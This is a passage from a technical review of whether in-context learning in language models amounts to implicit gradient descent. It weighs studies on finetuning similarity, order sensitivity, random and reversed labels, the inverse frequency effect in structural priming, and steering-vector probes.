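Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, and suppose in-context learning adds a random vector $r$ while finetuning adds another, $r'$. Let both be perpendicular to $z$ and to each other, with a squared length three times that of $z$. The new outputs are then twice as long as $z$, and the measured change for in-context learning is

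$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Finetuning gives the same expression with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both changes now contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is $1/4$, although $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. This is higher than both averages Dai and colleagues reported. The calculation doesn't show how much of their result came from the flaw, but when Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average similarity in the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

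Deutch and colleagues also tested untrained models, which can't perform in-context learning. Over the five tasks they reported, the average similarity of the attention outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. This is strong evidence that this similarity doesn't measure a learning algorithm acquired in pretraining. The result was less clear for changes in attention scores, where the average similarity was 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, so training may have somewhat affected where the model attends.

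Finetuning also uses information that a forward pass doesn't have. Back-propagation adjusts an early layer according to its effect on the final prediction, so the update depends on every later layer. When a model reads a prompt, an early layer can use only the output of the layers before it. Deutch and colleagues therefore designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer separately. This method turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updates the layer to reduce the cross-entropy of that prediction.

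This version is closer to what a decoder could do, since each layer would need only its own prediction and the next token. It raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores. These results slightly favour a local label-fitting loss over ordinary finetuning. But the local version also produced much larger gradients, which Deutch and colleagues could not rule out as the cause of the improvement.

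Dherin and colleagues found closer agreement with finetuning in their regression transformer, but this is weak evidence about language models. Each of that model's demonstration tokens contained both the input and the label, so no head had to retrieve the prediction from an earlier position.

### Order and output distributions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that in-context learning can't be ordinary gradient descent because it depends on the order of the demonstrations. A batch gradient step adds up the contributions of all examples, so reordering them doesn't change the step. Shen et al. gave LLaMA 7B the same eight news articles in 10 different orders, and its output probabilities varied.

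Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did in their finetuning. Shen and colleagues had compared in-context learning with two optimisers of this kind, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found it still considerably more sensitive to order.

But how much the order of the demonstrations matters depends on the size of the steps. Suppose two demonstrations share a key of length one and have labels 1 and 0, and the weights start at zero. With learning rate $\beta$, the delta rule predicts $\beta(1-\beta)$ if the label 1 comes first and $\beta$ if it comes last. The difference is $\beta^2$, which is 0.01 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.81 when $\beta$ is 0.9. So a model that is more sensitive to order than a particular optimiser could just be taking larger steps.

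Predictions made by copying labels can also depend on the order of the demonstrations. In a decoder, each demonstration's vectors contain information from earlier demonstrations, and an attention head may give recent tokens more weight. Order sensitivity therefore rules out an exact batch gradient step on fixed examples, but it doesn't help decide between label errors, copied labels and task recognition.

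Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of in-context learning and finetuning but, unlike Dai and colleagues, computed the finetuning loss only on the label. They used one to eight demonstrations from four classification tasks and measured how many of the 10 most probable next tokens the two methods had in common. The two methods consistently shared fewer of these tokens than two runs of in-context learning with the demonstrations in different orders.

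This shows that in-context learning differed from the kinds of finetuning tested, but not that it differs from gradient descent in general. Two versions of the model finetuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data usually had little overlap with each other either. Updating only the value matrix of one layer, as a guess at the implicit model, didn't remove the difference between finetuning and in-context learning. But a single matrix is a narrow guess, and finetuning it still uses back-propagation from the final output.

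They offered task recognition as a possible explanation for the gap. With eight demonstrations, finetuned LLaMA reached only 42% accuracy on news topics and 49% on film reviews. It needed many more examples to approach the accuracy of in-context learning, reaching 69% and 75% with 512. In-context learning may need fewer because the model can already classify a review and only has to recognise the task. This explanation is reasonable, but a good starting prediction would help a label-fitting step in the same way.

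Shen and colleagues also checked whether LLaMA's weights resemble those constructed by von Oswald and colleagues. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. Rotating the construction's coordinates would leave few zeros without changing its outputs, so sparsity is a poor test of whether the values contain errors.

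### Random and reversed labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels and found that small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, while the largest models often followed the reversed labels.

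The result with random labels shows that correct labels aren't always necessary. Researchers often take it as evidence for task recognition, but accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose a model already recognises the task and predicts 0.8 for a positive review, on a scale where 1 means positive and −1 negative. The prompt contains similar reviews, which shift the prediction by half the average of their values. The table gives the new prediction under each account.

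| Labels on the similar reviews | Values are errors | Values are copies | Task recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Half correct, half wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All wrong | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Under all three accounts, the model still answers "positive" when half the labels are wrong. If the values carry copies of the labels, random labels cancel out on average and leave the prediction unchanged. If the values carry label errors, the prediction moves towards zero, because the step fits it to labels that carry no information. This shift would change the model's confidence, but it wouldn't affect accuracy unless it was large. The most informative comparison is therefore between the model's confidence with random labels and its confidence with no demonstrations.

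The result with reversed labels shows that the largest models use the pairings of inputs and labels, which rules out pure task recognition in those models. It doesn't show whether they copy the labels or correct errors. In the table, reversing every correct label lowers the prediction by 1 under both accounts. The prediction becomes negative only under error correction, but it would also become negative under copying if the demonstrations had a slightly stronger effect.

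The two accounts also differ in how much a single wrong label matters. Suppose labels are coded as +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. If the values carry label errors, a correct "positive" label contributes 0.2 and a wrong "negative" label contributes −1.8, so one wrong label cancels nine correct ones. If the values carry copies of the labels, it cancels only one. Mixing a few wrong labels into an otherwise correct prompt would therefore be a better test than randomising all the labels.

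### Whether surprising examples have more effect

Psycholinguists have studied a similar question in people. People tend to reuse a sentence structure after encountering it, which is called structural priming. Some verbs usually take a double-object structure ("A girl bought a guy a coffee"), while others usually take a prepositional one ("A girl bought a coffee for a guy"). Priming is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb, which is called the inverse frequency effect. Many psycholinguists take this as evidence that people learn from prediction errors, because a structure that merely stayed active in memory would cause the same amount of priming whether or not it was expected.

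Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested language models for this effect. For each of 22 verbs, they measured the share of probability that the model gives to the prepositional structure. They then placed prime sentences before target sentences with different words and measured the same share for the targets. The prime serves as a demonstration, and its structure corresponds to the label. The verb's usual structure determines how much probability the model gives that label.

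If surprise matters, the prepositional share in the target should fall as the prime's verb becomes more strongly prepositional, whichever structure the prime has. A prepositional prime becomes less surprising and so raises that share less, while a double-object prime becomes more surprising and so lowers it more. The table gives the slopes for sentences in which the recipient is a pronoun, such as "bought him a coffee". An asterisk marks a slope whose 95% confidence interval lies below zero. The last column is the difference between the two fitted lines for a verb that never takes the prepositional structure.

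| Model | Slope, prepositional primes | Slope, double-object primes | Gap between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 | −0.007 | 0.092 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 | 0.089 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086* | 0.163 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059* | −0.099* | 0.178 |
| GPT-3 | −0.078* | −0.078* | 0.180 |

All the models showed ordinary priming, but only the larger ones showed a clear effect of surprise. Zhou and colleagues concluded that in-context learning computes an implicit error signal, at least in this case. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) also found an inverse frequency effect that depends on the verb.

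A simple model helps show how large the effect is. Let $b$ be the verb's prepositional share, and let $s$ be 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object one. If a prime changed the share in the target by $\eta(s-b)$, both slopes would be $-\eta$ and the gap between the lines would be $\eta$. If the target instead copied the prime, changing the share by $\eta s$, the gap would be the same but both slopes would be zero. In GPT-3, the slopes are about 43% as large as the gap, so the effect depends on surprise, but less than it would with a pure error signal. This is a rough estimate, because probabilities don't add linearly and the verb may also influence the target.

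The evidence is less robust than the larger models' results suggest. For sentences that used nouns instead of pronouns, every confidence interval included zero, although all the slopes in the Llama and GPT-3 models were negative. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn more from the pronoun sentences because such sentences are more common in ordinary text.

Bayesian inference can also produce an effect of surprise, so the effect is not specific to gradient descent. Suppose a model is unsure whether a text has a general preference for the prepositional structure, which would raise the log-odds of that structure by 1. For a verb with log-odds of −2, the preference raises the probability of a prepositional sentence from 0.12 to 0.27, so seeing one multiplies the odds of the preference by 2.3. For a verb with log-odds of 2, the probability only rises from 0.88 to 0.95 and the factor is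 1.1, so the more surprising sentence is stronger evidence about the kind of text. The inverse frequency effect therefore counts against plain copying, but it fits both a label-fitting loss and a version of task recognition that weighs evidence.

### Looking for the error inside the model

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the error signal in the hidden vectors of Llama models. Each prompt was several sentences with the same verb and structure. They recorded the vector at the verb of the last sentence and averaged it over 10 prompts. They then added this average, called a steering vector, at the verb of a new sentence with no prompt before it. In Llama 2 13B, steering vectors from layer 15 onwards made the new sentence more likely to take the structure used in the prompts.

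The steering vectors didn't reproduce the inverse frequency effect. Vectors from verbs that usually take the prepositional structure pushed the model more strongly towards it, whereas an error signal should have pushed less strongly. In this respect, the vectors behaved like a copied preference.

Zhou and colleagues then defined an error as the verb's prepositional share minus the structure of the prime, coded 0 or 1 as above. They found a direction in the steering vectors that predicted this error and moved the vectors along it. From layer 15 onwards, the edits changed the model's preferences as error-driven learning predicts. They concluded that the vectors contain information about the error, but that adding them to a sentence doesn't make the model use that information as in-context learning does.

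The presence of this information is only limited evidence that the model computes an error. The error is the difference between two quantities, so a linear regression can recover it from any vector that encodes both, even if the model never subtracts one from the other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of the prime accounts for much of their error variable. They also recorded vectors only at the verb, before the structure of that sentence became clear, so they could have missed an error signal at a later word.

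Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, separated the effects of words before and after a surprise. A garden-path sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first suggests that the man hunted the deer, until "ran" shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause. In a decoder, the vectors for "the deer" can't change when "ran" arrives, so only the vectors from "ran" onwards can contain the error or the corrected analysis.

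Ding found that the abandoned analysis continued to affect how models processed later text. Across 22 models, a garden-path sentence made the models more likely to treat a noun in a later sentence as an object. The effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun was an object. Ding then replaced the vectors for "the deer" with ones from a version with a comma after "hunted", which makes the correct analysis clear from the start. In nine models, this left on average 37% of the effect, while replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" left almost all of it. The models were therefore mostly using information stored before "ran", as expected if later errors do not correct the stored copy.

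Ding also tested the effect of surprise by keeping the sentence the same up to "the deer" and varying only the continuation. In three models, a more surprising continuation primed them more strongly for the same construction later, while in two others it had almost no effect. Ding attributes the effect to the vectors from the surprising word onwards, which is where a decoder would have to compute an error. Because the text before the surprise was the same, this is a cleaner test than comparing different verbs, though it concerns sentence structure rather than task labels.

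A second experiment is closer to changing a label. Ding gave nine models prompts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and compared them with prompts in which the first sentence was about a dinner. Eight of the models were more likely to answer "Thursday" after the corrected prompts than after the comparison prompts. A delta rule with a learning rate of 1 and the same key for both statements would have replaced the old value completely. The result fits additive storage, but also error correction with smaller steps or somewhat different keys.

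In six of the nine models, the old value affected the answer through the tokens after the first statement, including the correction itself, so the correction's vectors contained information about the value it replaced. A label error would require these vectors to combine both values, with the old value subtracted. However, the old value increased the probability of its own answer, as a copy would.

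Neither of these studies isolates the values at label tokens. Steering vectors are hidden vectors taken from one position, and Ding's replacements changed keys and values together, so their effect could come from a different value or a different attention weight. A direct test would use prompts in which a demonstration ends with the same label but the model expects that label to different degrees. The researcher would then multiply each head's value at the label token by the head's output matrix and measure how much the result favours that label in the query's prediction. As the label becomes more expected, this contribution should stay the same if the value is a copy of the label, but shrink towards zero if it is a label error, even with the attention weights held fixed.
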